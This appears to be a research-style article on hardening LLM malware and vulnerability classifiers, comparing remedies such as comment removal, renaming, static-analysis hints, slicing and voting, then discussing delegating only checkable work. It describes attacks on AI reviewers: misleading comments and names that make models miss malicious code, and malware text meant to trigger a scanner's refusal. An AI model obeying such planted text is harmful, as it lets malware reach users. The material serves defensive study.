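To compare an old code classifier with a new one, the team can keep the files and their edited versions and run both systems on them. McNemar's test on the unedited files shows whether detection has changed, and the flip rates show whether the new system is more sensitive to edits. The team should measure noise again for the new system, because a higher flip rate may just mean more noise. Resubmitting a few dozen unchanged files every week can also reveal unannounced changes by the provider. Over time, the team should replace some of the files with recent ones, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to pass the same test may do worse on new code.

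## Preparing the code and adding a second source of evidence

If a test shows that comments or names change a classifier's verdicts, its developers can alter the code before the model reads it, change the instructions, or add evidence from another source. Each remedy has a drawback, which may be lost information, extra model calls or more false alarms.

### Removing comments

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before analysis and calls this "trivial but highly effective", but it reports no test of the method. Deleting comments is certain to stop them from affecting the verdict. The three versions of the copying script are identical without their comments, so any remaining difference between their verdicts is noise.

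The deletion has to follow the language's grammar. Two slashes start a comment in JavaScript, but they also appear in web addresses, so a crude search-and-delete could remove the address to which a script sends stolen data. A parser avoids this mistake. In Python, two lines are enough:

```python
import ast
clean = ast.unparse(ast.parse(code))
```

This rebuilds the program from its parsed structure, which also changes the layout and line numbers. It keeps docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions, because a running program can read them. It also keeps names and printed messages. Lam and colleagues found that misleading printed messages did about as much harm as misleading comments.

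Thornton tested comment removal and three other remedies in a separate trial of 4,646 runs on four commercial models. The table gives detection rates, with two rows from the main experiment for comparison.

| Condition | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances, no remedy | 92.7% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Bare code, no remedy | 93.3% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
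| Comments removed | 93.2% | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% |
| Two passes, with and without comments | 96.1% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Warnings about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| Static-analysis findings supplied | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% |

Thornton advises against removing comments, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. But removing the comments produces the bare program, on which DeepSeek Chat had already scored 89%. The fall is therefore the same difference between commented and bare code as in the main experiment, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better without the comments.

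The rows in the table are not strictly comparable. The trial had about 290 runs for each model and remedy, so the rates apparently pool several kinds of comment, including the elaborate ones that Thornton tried on only 30 programs. The paper also reports that, of 57 earlier misses, removal caught 17, two passes caught 20, static-analysis findings caught 27 and warnings caught none. Yet average detection was higher with warnings than without a remedy, which could not happen on the same programs if warnings caught nothing new. The published rates also imply fewer than 30 earlier misses for these four models. Differences of two or three points between rows may therefore come from the mix of programs.

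Other experiments give better evidence of what is lost when comments are removed. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tested models on planted flaws in software that moves assets between blockchains. With the original comments, gpt-oss-120b correctly diagnosed the flaw in 306 of 400 runs, compared with 218 without them. Most of the improvement came where the comments hinted at the flaw, so the model may have read the answer instead of working it out from the code. Such hints are still useful in practice, because a comment describing a check that the code lacks shows a reviewer where to look.

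Comments can also help models repair code. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models trained with comments fixed about two to three times as many bugs when comments were available. But *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) found that comments usually helped models trained for that task, but did not consistently help GPT-4o-mini. Comments could also lower accuracy by taking up space that the code needed.

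Removing comments works better for questions about what code does than for questions about intent. Without its comments, the copying script gives no indication of whether it is a backup, so a model asked to classify it as malicious or benign can only guess. Removing comments can also discard evidence of malice, since several of Cloudflare's models flagged more scripts when the scripts contained 1,000 reassuring comments. A developer can keep that evidence by having a separate program search the comments before deleting them.

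### Replacing names with neutral ones

Cloudflare also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones such as `variable1`, again without reporting a trial. This makes programs that differ only in their local variable names identical, but the model loses the information in accurate names.

GPT-4o-mini's results on Shen and colleagues' matching task allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. Neutral renaming would lower accuracy by 8.6 points on honestly named programs and raise it by 11.8 points on misleadingly named ones. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 42% of programs had misleading names. On the easier task of choosing between two descriptions, placeholder names barely lowered accuracy for three of the four models.

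In malware screening, the overall share of misleading names matters less than their share among malicious files, because attackers choose the names in those files and a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. The placeholders should also be short and easy to tell apart. Long random names made the judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment more lenient, and look-alike names caused the largest losses in Le and colleagues' tests.

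### Two passes, warnings and sceptical instructions

Some remedies keep the comments but try to limit their influence. In one of these, two-pass review, the model judged each program once with comments and once without, and Thornton counted a flaw as detected if either pass found it. The two passes together detected 96.1% of flaws on average.

A second pass would raise detection even if comments had no effect, because random variation in the verdicts gives the model another chance to flag the flaw. Thornton did not control for this by having the model judge the same version twice. A second pass can also add false alarms. For example, if each pass flags 5% of harmless files, the two together flag between 5% and 10%. Thornton tested only vulnerable programs, so the trial does not measure this increase. The method also doubles the number of calls, so Thornton recommends it only for critical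 code, such as code that handles logins or payments. A developer could instead send a file to a person when the two passes disagree.

A program searched the comments for about 30 suspicious text patterns and added a warning to the model's instructions when it found one. According to Thornton, the model still missed everything it had missed before, because the comments had not caused those misses. A fixed list of patterns also misses wording that its author did not foresee, and it can match an honest record of a security review.

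The simplest remedy is to tell the model to treat comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code. False assurances led to 14 new misses in the five commercial models under the plain prompt and four under this sceptical one. There were ten under a third prompt, which required the model to trace data through the program in set steps.

The drop from 14 new misses to four is encouraging but hard to interpret. Many of the 14 under the plain prompt may have been noise, since they came with 13 new catches. Thornton does not report new catches for the sceptical prompt. The trial also included no safe programs, so it cannot show whether the sceptical prompt made the models flag more code in general.

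An experiment on a related problem suggests that such instructions are unreliable. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes about C and C++ functions, and some of the notes falsely stated that a safety check existed. Presenting these statements as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the wording. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Liu and Gao also cite an experiment in which isolating code from comments the model could not verify worked better than telling the model to distrust those comments.

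### Findings from static analysis

Static-analysis tools apply fixed rules to code without running it, so a reassuring comment usually does not affect them. Thornton ran such tools first and added their findings to the prompt. The prompt might list a possible database injection on line 15 for the model to verify. The model then has a specific claim to check instead of an open-ended search, and the review still takes only one call. Average detection was 96.9%, the highest in the trial.

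The trial favoured this remedy because Thornton had confirmed that static-analysis tools could detect every flaw in the collection, so the results do not show how well it works on flaws that the tools miss. Keyword scoring may also have inflated the results, since a model could get credit for repeating a flaw's name from a tool's finding, even if it dismissed that finding. The trial did not measure false positives.

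Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They wrote an analyser that lists each risky operation, the checks that protect it and any checks that seem to be missing. Supplying all the true notes raised accuracy by only two points in the two configurations tested, which was not statistically significant.

False notes claiming that a check existed lowered detection by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes claiming that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and in two configurations they helped the model recognise repaired functions as safe.

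The models' answers suggest that this happens because an alarm gives a model something to look for, whereas an assurance seems to make it stop looking. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance, but in its reviews it often did not check.

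Liu and Gao therefore added a separate call that checks every note against the code and gives the reviewing model a list of the claims the code contradicts. On 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls. A developer could also try it on security claims in comments, though many of those claims concern protections outside the file, which the model cannot check.

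False alarms do more harm when a model writes code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models tended to follow an analyser's warnings even when these were wrong, and that telling them to ignore such warnings was not enough. It recommends filtering out warnings about required program behaviour before they reach the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reverses the roles by having the model select the relevant code and build a small program around it, while a precise static analyser decides whether a warning is false. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, the system dismissed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Methods that leave the decision to the model missed confirmed bugs with every model tested. With only 40 confirmed bugs in the test, the system's true miss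 rate could still be about 7%.

### Program slicing

Models often miss malware in large files, so it may help to give them less code. Program slicing starts from a sensitive operation, such as sending data or running a command, and works backwards, keeping only the statements that can affect it. In the copying script, a slice from `shutil.copy2` keeps the two paths and the loop but drops `print("done")`. A slicer that follows only variables would also drop the line that creates the target folder, even though copying can fail if that folder doesn't exist.

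Taint slicing keeps less code because it follows only the data that moves from a source, such as the settings where a computer stores passwords, to a sensitive operation. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, used it to reduce the median package from 3,594 tokens to 228. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open model, caught 55.5% of the malicious packages when it read all the code in 500-token pieces and 72.9% when it read the slices. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 87.1% to 96.2%.

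These results cover only packages in which the slicer found code to keep. It returned nothing for 44% of the 2,600 malicious packages, often because they constructed code while running. If a system labelled all of those benign, its detection rate would be about 41%. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues recommend decoding such packages first or running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for suspicious code.

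Besides slicing, CASHEWS, the preparation tool that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built, decodes hidden code, separates the modules in a bundled file, shortens long names and strings, and removes comments. As a safeguard, it skips slicing if a file is too complex, if it finds no sensitive operation, or if the code to be kept can run text as a program.

Because of these limits, slicing ran on only 27% of the 512 large files, and its median reduction was 0.6% of the tokens. Most of the improvement on large files therefore came from the other steps, which let the detectors read files that had been too long. After preparation, 27 single-prompt misses became detections and 18 detections became misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

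Preparation can also make results worse on ordinary files. Over the whole collection, the share of malware that GPT-5.6 Luna missed rose from 7.3% to 8.0% with a single prompt and from 9.5% to 13.1% with a three-stage prompt. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore recommend the tool mainly for large files. It took a median of 30 seconds on those files. The tool can remove malicious code that uses an operation missing from its list of sensitive operations, as can any slicer that relies on a fixed list.

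Neither malware experiment tested whether slicing reduces flips after a behaviour-preserving edit. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested this for vulnerability detection and reports that slices filtered out irrelevant changes, but that the benefit varied between datasets. Slicing removes code that cannot affect the sensitive operation, but misleading names in the remaining code can still influence the model.

### Voting over several versions

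The majority vote that made results more stable across prompt layouts can also include verdicts on renamed copies of the code. It reduces random variation and effects specific to one version, but it can't correct a shift that all the versions share.

Suppose a model samples its label, and a malicious file has a 60% chance of the label "malicious". A majority vote over five independent runs raises the chance of a correct verdict to 68%. Now suppose that a comment lowers the 60% to 36% and that every version contains the comment. Voting then makes the error more consistent:

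| Runs in the vote | Chance of "malicious" without the comment | Chance with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 68% | 25% |
| 15 | 79% | 13% |

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), a majority vote over five renamed copies of the code lowered the success rate of deliberately misleading names by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points in three models.

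Voting can help more if the versions differ in whatever causes the shift, for example if some have no comments. The votes can also come from different models. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught a somewhat different set of vulnerabilities. But votes from different models are not fully independent, because the same text can push several models in the same direction, as their responses to reassuring prompts in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment suggest.

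### When there is no verdict

A refusal, an unreadable answer, a timeout or an empty slice should never count as benign. The safe default is further review:

```python
def next_step(label):
    if label == "malicious":
        return "block"
    if label == "benign":
        return "pass"
    return "review"
```

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malware from June 2026 that included text meant to make a model refuse to analyse the file. In some tests, a safety filter outside the model replaced an analysis that had already begun to identify the malicious code. The same model could refuse through one service and flag the file through another, so developers need to test refusals through the service they use in production.

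Cohen recommends sending a file that the model refuses to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Simple rules were enough to catch this malware. For example, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and do not need to run, but it started a script during installation.

The number of reviews this rule requires depends on how often the system fails to reach a verdict. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign because people could not check them all at the scale of npm. With single prompts, 3.2% of the files in their collection were unreadable, which would mean 320 reviews for every 10,000 files. After preparation, with only selected parts of the longest files submitted, 0.1% were unreadable, which would mean about ten reviews. The system should also record which parts the model read, because a benign verdict on selected parts does not cover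 the rest of the file.

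## Giving models only work that can be checked

None of these remedies makes a verdict certain, so someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. Many programmers avoid that decision by giving models only tasks whose results they can confirm, with a test, a run or a quick inspection, in far less effort than doing the task would take. Writing a function that has to pass existing tests is such a task, but deciding whether an unfamiliar file is safe usually isn't.

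### What developers delegate

The practice was already common at the AI company Anthropic in August 2025. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025). They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, boring or unimportant. One praised Claude for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They mostly handled high-level design themselves, along with decisions that required knowledge of the organisation.

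On average, the staff used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had a matching question about the following year, with 0–20% as the lowest of five options. If the question about current work used the same options, some of these people may have meant that they could delegate nothing. Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others took it to mean light checking. They were also employees who answered under their own names about their own company's product. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are far behind current ones.

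The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on a 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users. About 33% said AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said their entire job. So about half the users put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker result than the headline claims. Tasks that AI can handle may also still need checking.

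Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers when they chose to work without a coding agent. The most common answer, given by 59%, was when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, while 38% chose to do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Developers gave agents a lot of autonomy more often in testing (53%) than in security and compliance work (39%).

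Ease of checking could explain that difference, but the type of activity accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 27.6% for differences between developers. Personal habit therefore seems to matter more than the type of activity, although each type includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks.

People also tend to decide for themselves what counts as success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work is finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

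### When checking pays

A simple cost rule captures most of these reasons. Delegate a task when

*m* + *v* + *e*(*qh* + (1 − *q*)*L*) < *h*

Here *m* is the cost of writing the prompt, *v* the cost of checking the result, *e* the model's error rate, and *q* the chance that the check catches an error. Doing the task oneself costs *h*, and a missed error costs *L*. If the check catches an error, the person then does the task at cost *h*.

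Suppose a prompt takes 1 minute, a check 5 minutes and the task itself 30 minutes. The model is wrong 10% of the time, the check catches 95% of errors, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Delegating then takes about 12 minutes on average. Without the check, it takes 61 minutes, about twice as long as doing the task by hand. The table changes one figure at a time, with all times in minutes.

| Case | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking | Do it oneself |
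|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.9 | 61 | 30 |
| The task takes only 10 minutes | 9.95 | 61 | 10 |
| A missed error costs only 10 minutes | 8.9 | 2 | 30 |
| The check takes 25 minutes | 31.9 | 61 | 30 |
| The check catches only half the errors | 37.5 | 61 | 30 |

Delegating the ten-minute task saves almost no time, which is consistent with one Anthropic engineer's comment that they rarely used Claude for anything shorter. Throwaway code is best left unchecked because errors in it do little harm. In the original example, delegation is worthwhile only if the check catches at least 63% of errors.

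*L* also depends on whether someone can undo the damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists both reversibility and verifiability among the task properties that matter for delegation.

The rule leaves out human error. If the person would also get the task wrong 5% of the time, doing it by hand takes 60 minutes on average (30 + 0.05 × 600), while delegating with a check takes about 15. The rule also doesn't count what people learn from doing the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

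In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) include human error in a more general model, where a worker chooses whether to do a task, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. They show that a small difference in checking skill can abruptly change which option is best.

They also show that a sensible choice for the worker can be bad for the employer. Suppose that the company loses 600 minutes to a missed error, but the developer who missed it loses only 20. Delegating then takes the developer 3 minutes on average without a check and 9 with one, so the developer is better off skipping the check. The company still loses 61 minutes on average when the developer skips it.

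### Flags and clearances

In malware review, a model's claim that code is harmful is easier to check than a claim that it is safe. One harmful line is enough to justify a flag, and a reviewer can check a claim such as "this line sends credentials to that address" by reading the line or by running the program in a sandbox and watching its connections. The claim "this file is benign" covers everything the file might do, on any machine and at any time, so no single line can justify it.

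Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 packages, 10 of them malicious, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 109 packages and clears the other 9,891. At 15 minutes per package, inspecting the flagged ones takes about 27 hours. Inspecting the cleared ones would take almost 2,500 hours, so in practice nobody does it.

These proportions are realistic. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scanned more than 20,000 new packages on PyPI over four months. Its developers reported 32, and PyPI confirmed and removed 19, or about 1 in 1,000 of the packages scanned. The true share of malware could be higher, because the results cover only what the detector flagged. The Endor Labs trial could also have missed malware, because Plate reviewed every flag by hand but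 only spot-checked the rest.

The volume at PyPI makes it hard to do otherwise. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counts more than 3.9 million new files and says its staff processed just over 2,000 malware reports.

A reviewer can reject a flag created by a flip to malicious, but a flip to benign removes the file from the reviewer's list. If a misleading comment gets one malicious package through, the reviewers have 108 flags to inspect instead of 109, with no sign that one is missing.

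A general threshold shift can look like an improvement. Suppose someone rewords the prompt and the classifier becomes more reluctant to flag anything, with *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) both falling by 0.5. Detection drops from 95% to 87%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.24%. The reviewers now receive about 32 flags instead of 109, and 27% of them are malware, up from 9%. But the average number of malicious packages that get through has risen from 0.5 to 1.3.

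A system can be far less reliable when it clears a file than when it flags one. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a test of an AI agent on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automated tools could not classify. When the agent flagged a file, it was right 89% of the time, but it caught only 26% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 4%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about half of the files it did not flag were malicious.

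### Turning a verdict into evidence

A developer can ask the model for a specific claim that someone can test, along with the verdict or in place of it.

| Verdict | Checkable version | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This file is malicious | The harmful lines and what each one does | Read those lines |
| This package steals credentials | The address it will contact and the data it will send | Install it in a sandbox with fake credentials and record the traffic |
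| This function is vulnerable | An input that triggers the flaw | Run the input on the function before and after a fix |
| This script is correct | A test based on its stated purpose | Run the test on sample files |

A model could predict that the copying script will copy `a.conf` but not `notes.txt`. A test with two sample files can check this in seconds, regardless of the comment about backups. The test cannot show whether the person running the script has permission to copy the files.

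Software can do part of the checking. If the model has to quote each line it relies on, this function confirms that the quotation is real:

```python
def quote_is_real(code, number, quote):
    lines = code.splitlines()
    return (bool(quote.strip())
            and 1 <= number <= len(lines)
            and quote.strip() == lines[number - 1].strip())
```

The function catches invented lines but not misread ones, so a person still has to judge whether the line does what the model claims. If the function searches a copy of the code with its comments replaced by blank lines, it also rejects evidence that is only a comment. Comments can still influence which claims the model makes, but they can't make a false claim about the code pass a sound test.

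PyPI already applies this principle to people who report malware. Its reporting form, described in *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), asks them for a link to the file or lines that show the problem.

GitHub describes a similar system in *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*. The company's security researchers use models, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, to sort alerts from a static-analysis tool. The model must give a file and line number for the facts it collects. A later step discards reports with missing or inconsistent information, and a person reviews the rest. The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities within months. It did not ask the model to write an exploit or let it run any code, so the reviewer made the final check by reading.

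GitHub's reports can also let reviewers check a dismissal. For one alert that the model judged false, the report lists seven reasons why an attacker could not exploit the suspected flaw. A reviewer can go through this list because it concerns a single alert, but nobody could write a comparable list for every flaw a whole project might contain.

Microsoft's agent, Project Ire, examines a program function by function and logs the evidence for its verdict. A separate tool compares the claims in the final report with that log. In one report, the agent suggested that a function was meant to hinder analysis, and the tool marked the claim as unsupported. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, every claim now refers to something the agent observed. Reaching a verdict from those claims still requires judgement, because malware classification, in Microsoft's words, "lacks a computable validator".

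*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system whose agents decode hidden text and look up suspicious addresses. In one package, the agents decoded a concealed command containing a Dropbox link and found that seven security vendors had flagged the link. A reviewer can repeat each step. The system caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages on the first try and wrongly flagged two of 2,475 harmless ones.

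Toda and Mori also asked three security professionals to rate reports on three packages from 1 to 5. The reports on two malicious packages averaged 4.0 and 4.2 for completeness, and both averaged 4.0 for reliability. The report on a harmless package averaged 2.9 for completeness and 3.0 for reliability. This is weak evidence, with only three raters and one harmless package, but it fits the difference between flags and clearances, since a report can quote a harmful line but has nothing similar to quote when the package is harmless.

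*MARS* (2026) tests another design, in which a model lists a program's behaviours and a fixed scoring rule turns the list into a verdict. The same list always gives the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which behaviours produced it. The list can still change, because some of the text the model reads may come from the attacker.

A "no bug" verdict is easier to check when the model has to put its assumptions into code, as in the driver experiment described earlier, than when it only explains the verdict in writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* points out that people can inspect that code and the static analyser's output without relying on the model. An automatic validation step can also reject limits on the input that the model invented.

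### When the checks are poor

This rule assumes that people check the work properly, and surveys suggest that many do not. Among the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73.3% ran AI-written code and looked at the output, but only 26.7% used unit tests and 25.0% thoroughly read every line before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Scientists who program seem to check even less. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% described running the code to see whether it produced errors, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Such a run can prove very little. For example, if the source folder contains no `.conf` files, the copying script copies nothing, produces no error and prints "done".

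Code reviewers can be just as quick to approve changes. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that they often accepted AI-written changes to build files, which control how software is assembled, with only an "LGTM" (looks good to me).

Part of the reason is the volume of code that agents produce. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. Agents can also do harm that never appears in the finished code, for example by running a risky command or reading secret files. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often let an agent take at least one type of action like these without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

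Data from medicine suggest that a human check can miss most of an AI's errors. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases alone and again with an AI's answers. The clinician was fully correct in 17 cases alone, the AI in 14, and the two together in 15. Under their model, the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors, far below the 63% that the programming example requires. However, this estimate depends on the one-case difference between the AI's score alone and the score of the two together.

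Evidence can also take a lot of work to check. When Ryan and colleagues asked models to identify the signs of malice in Python packages, 73.9% of the answers mixed correct signs with false ones. More than 80% would have taken an analyst a lot of effort to clean up. A long list of suspicions can therefore take longer to check than the file itself. Asking for only the strongest piece of evidence may work better, since one confirmed harmful line is enough to block a package.

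### Fading skill and dormant code

Checking also requires skill, which people may lose if they stop writing code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Some of its staff solve problems without Claude to stay in practice. Losing skill lowers *q* in the cost rule, possibly without the person noticing, so a task that was once safe to delegate may become unsafe.

The interviews record a worry about this but do not measure any decline. The later analysis of Claude Code sessions indirectly supports the idea that expertise matters. Firm evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise in the task. But a model rated that expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, so some of the connection is built into the measure.

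Sandboxes have a different weakness, because they show only what a program does during one run. Toda and Mori describe a package called `ethereim` that decrypted its hidden code only on Windows, so a Linux sandbox would have recorded nothing suspicious. Other malware waits before acting, and CHASE's sandbox stops after one minute. CHASE also analyzes only the files that run when someone installs or imports a package. An earlier study that Toda and Mori cite found that 87.6% of malicious packages act at those two moments, which leaves about one in eight that do not.

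A sandbox works well on malware that acts immediately. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of two popular packages, `litellm` and `telnyx`, that collected credentials during installation and sent them to a remote server. Installing either release in a sandbox with fake credentials would probably have exposed it. Observing a connection that the model predicted confirms its reason for flagging the code, but a run in which nothing happens is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

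### Judgments without a cheap check

A package registry has to decide which packages to inspect, so it cannot limit itself to questions whose answers can be checked. The cost rule compares delegating a task with doing it oneself, but a registry with 10,000 new packages cannot spend 2,500 hours inspecting them, and its realistic alternative is to leave most of them unexamined. In the earlier example, all 10 malicious packages would then go undetected, compared with an average of 0.5 when the classifier selects 109 packages for inspection. A verdict that nobody can check is still useful for choosing what to inspect, provided that people read "not flagged" as "not yet examined".

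Randomly checking the packages that the classifier cleared would not reveal much. If one of the 9,891 cleared packages is malicious, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has about a 3% chance of finding it. Running the sensitivity test described earlier on known malware is far more informative, although new malware may be harder to detect.

The other option is to reduce the damage from a wrong clearance. A company can run a newly cleared package without access to passwords or the internet, which lowers *L* even if *q* stays low. Developers want similar limits on coding agents. Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to allow more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions people can restrict, observe or undo.
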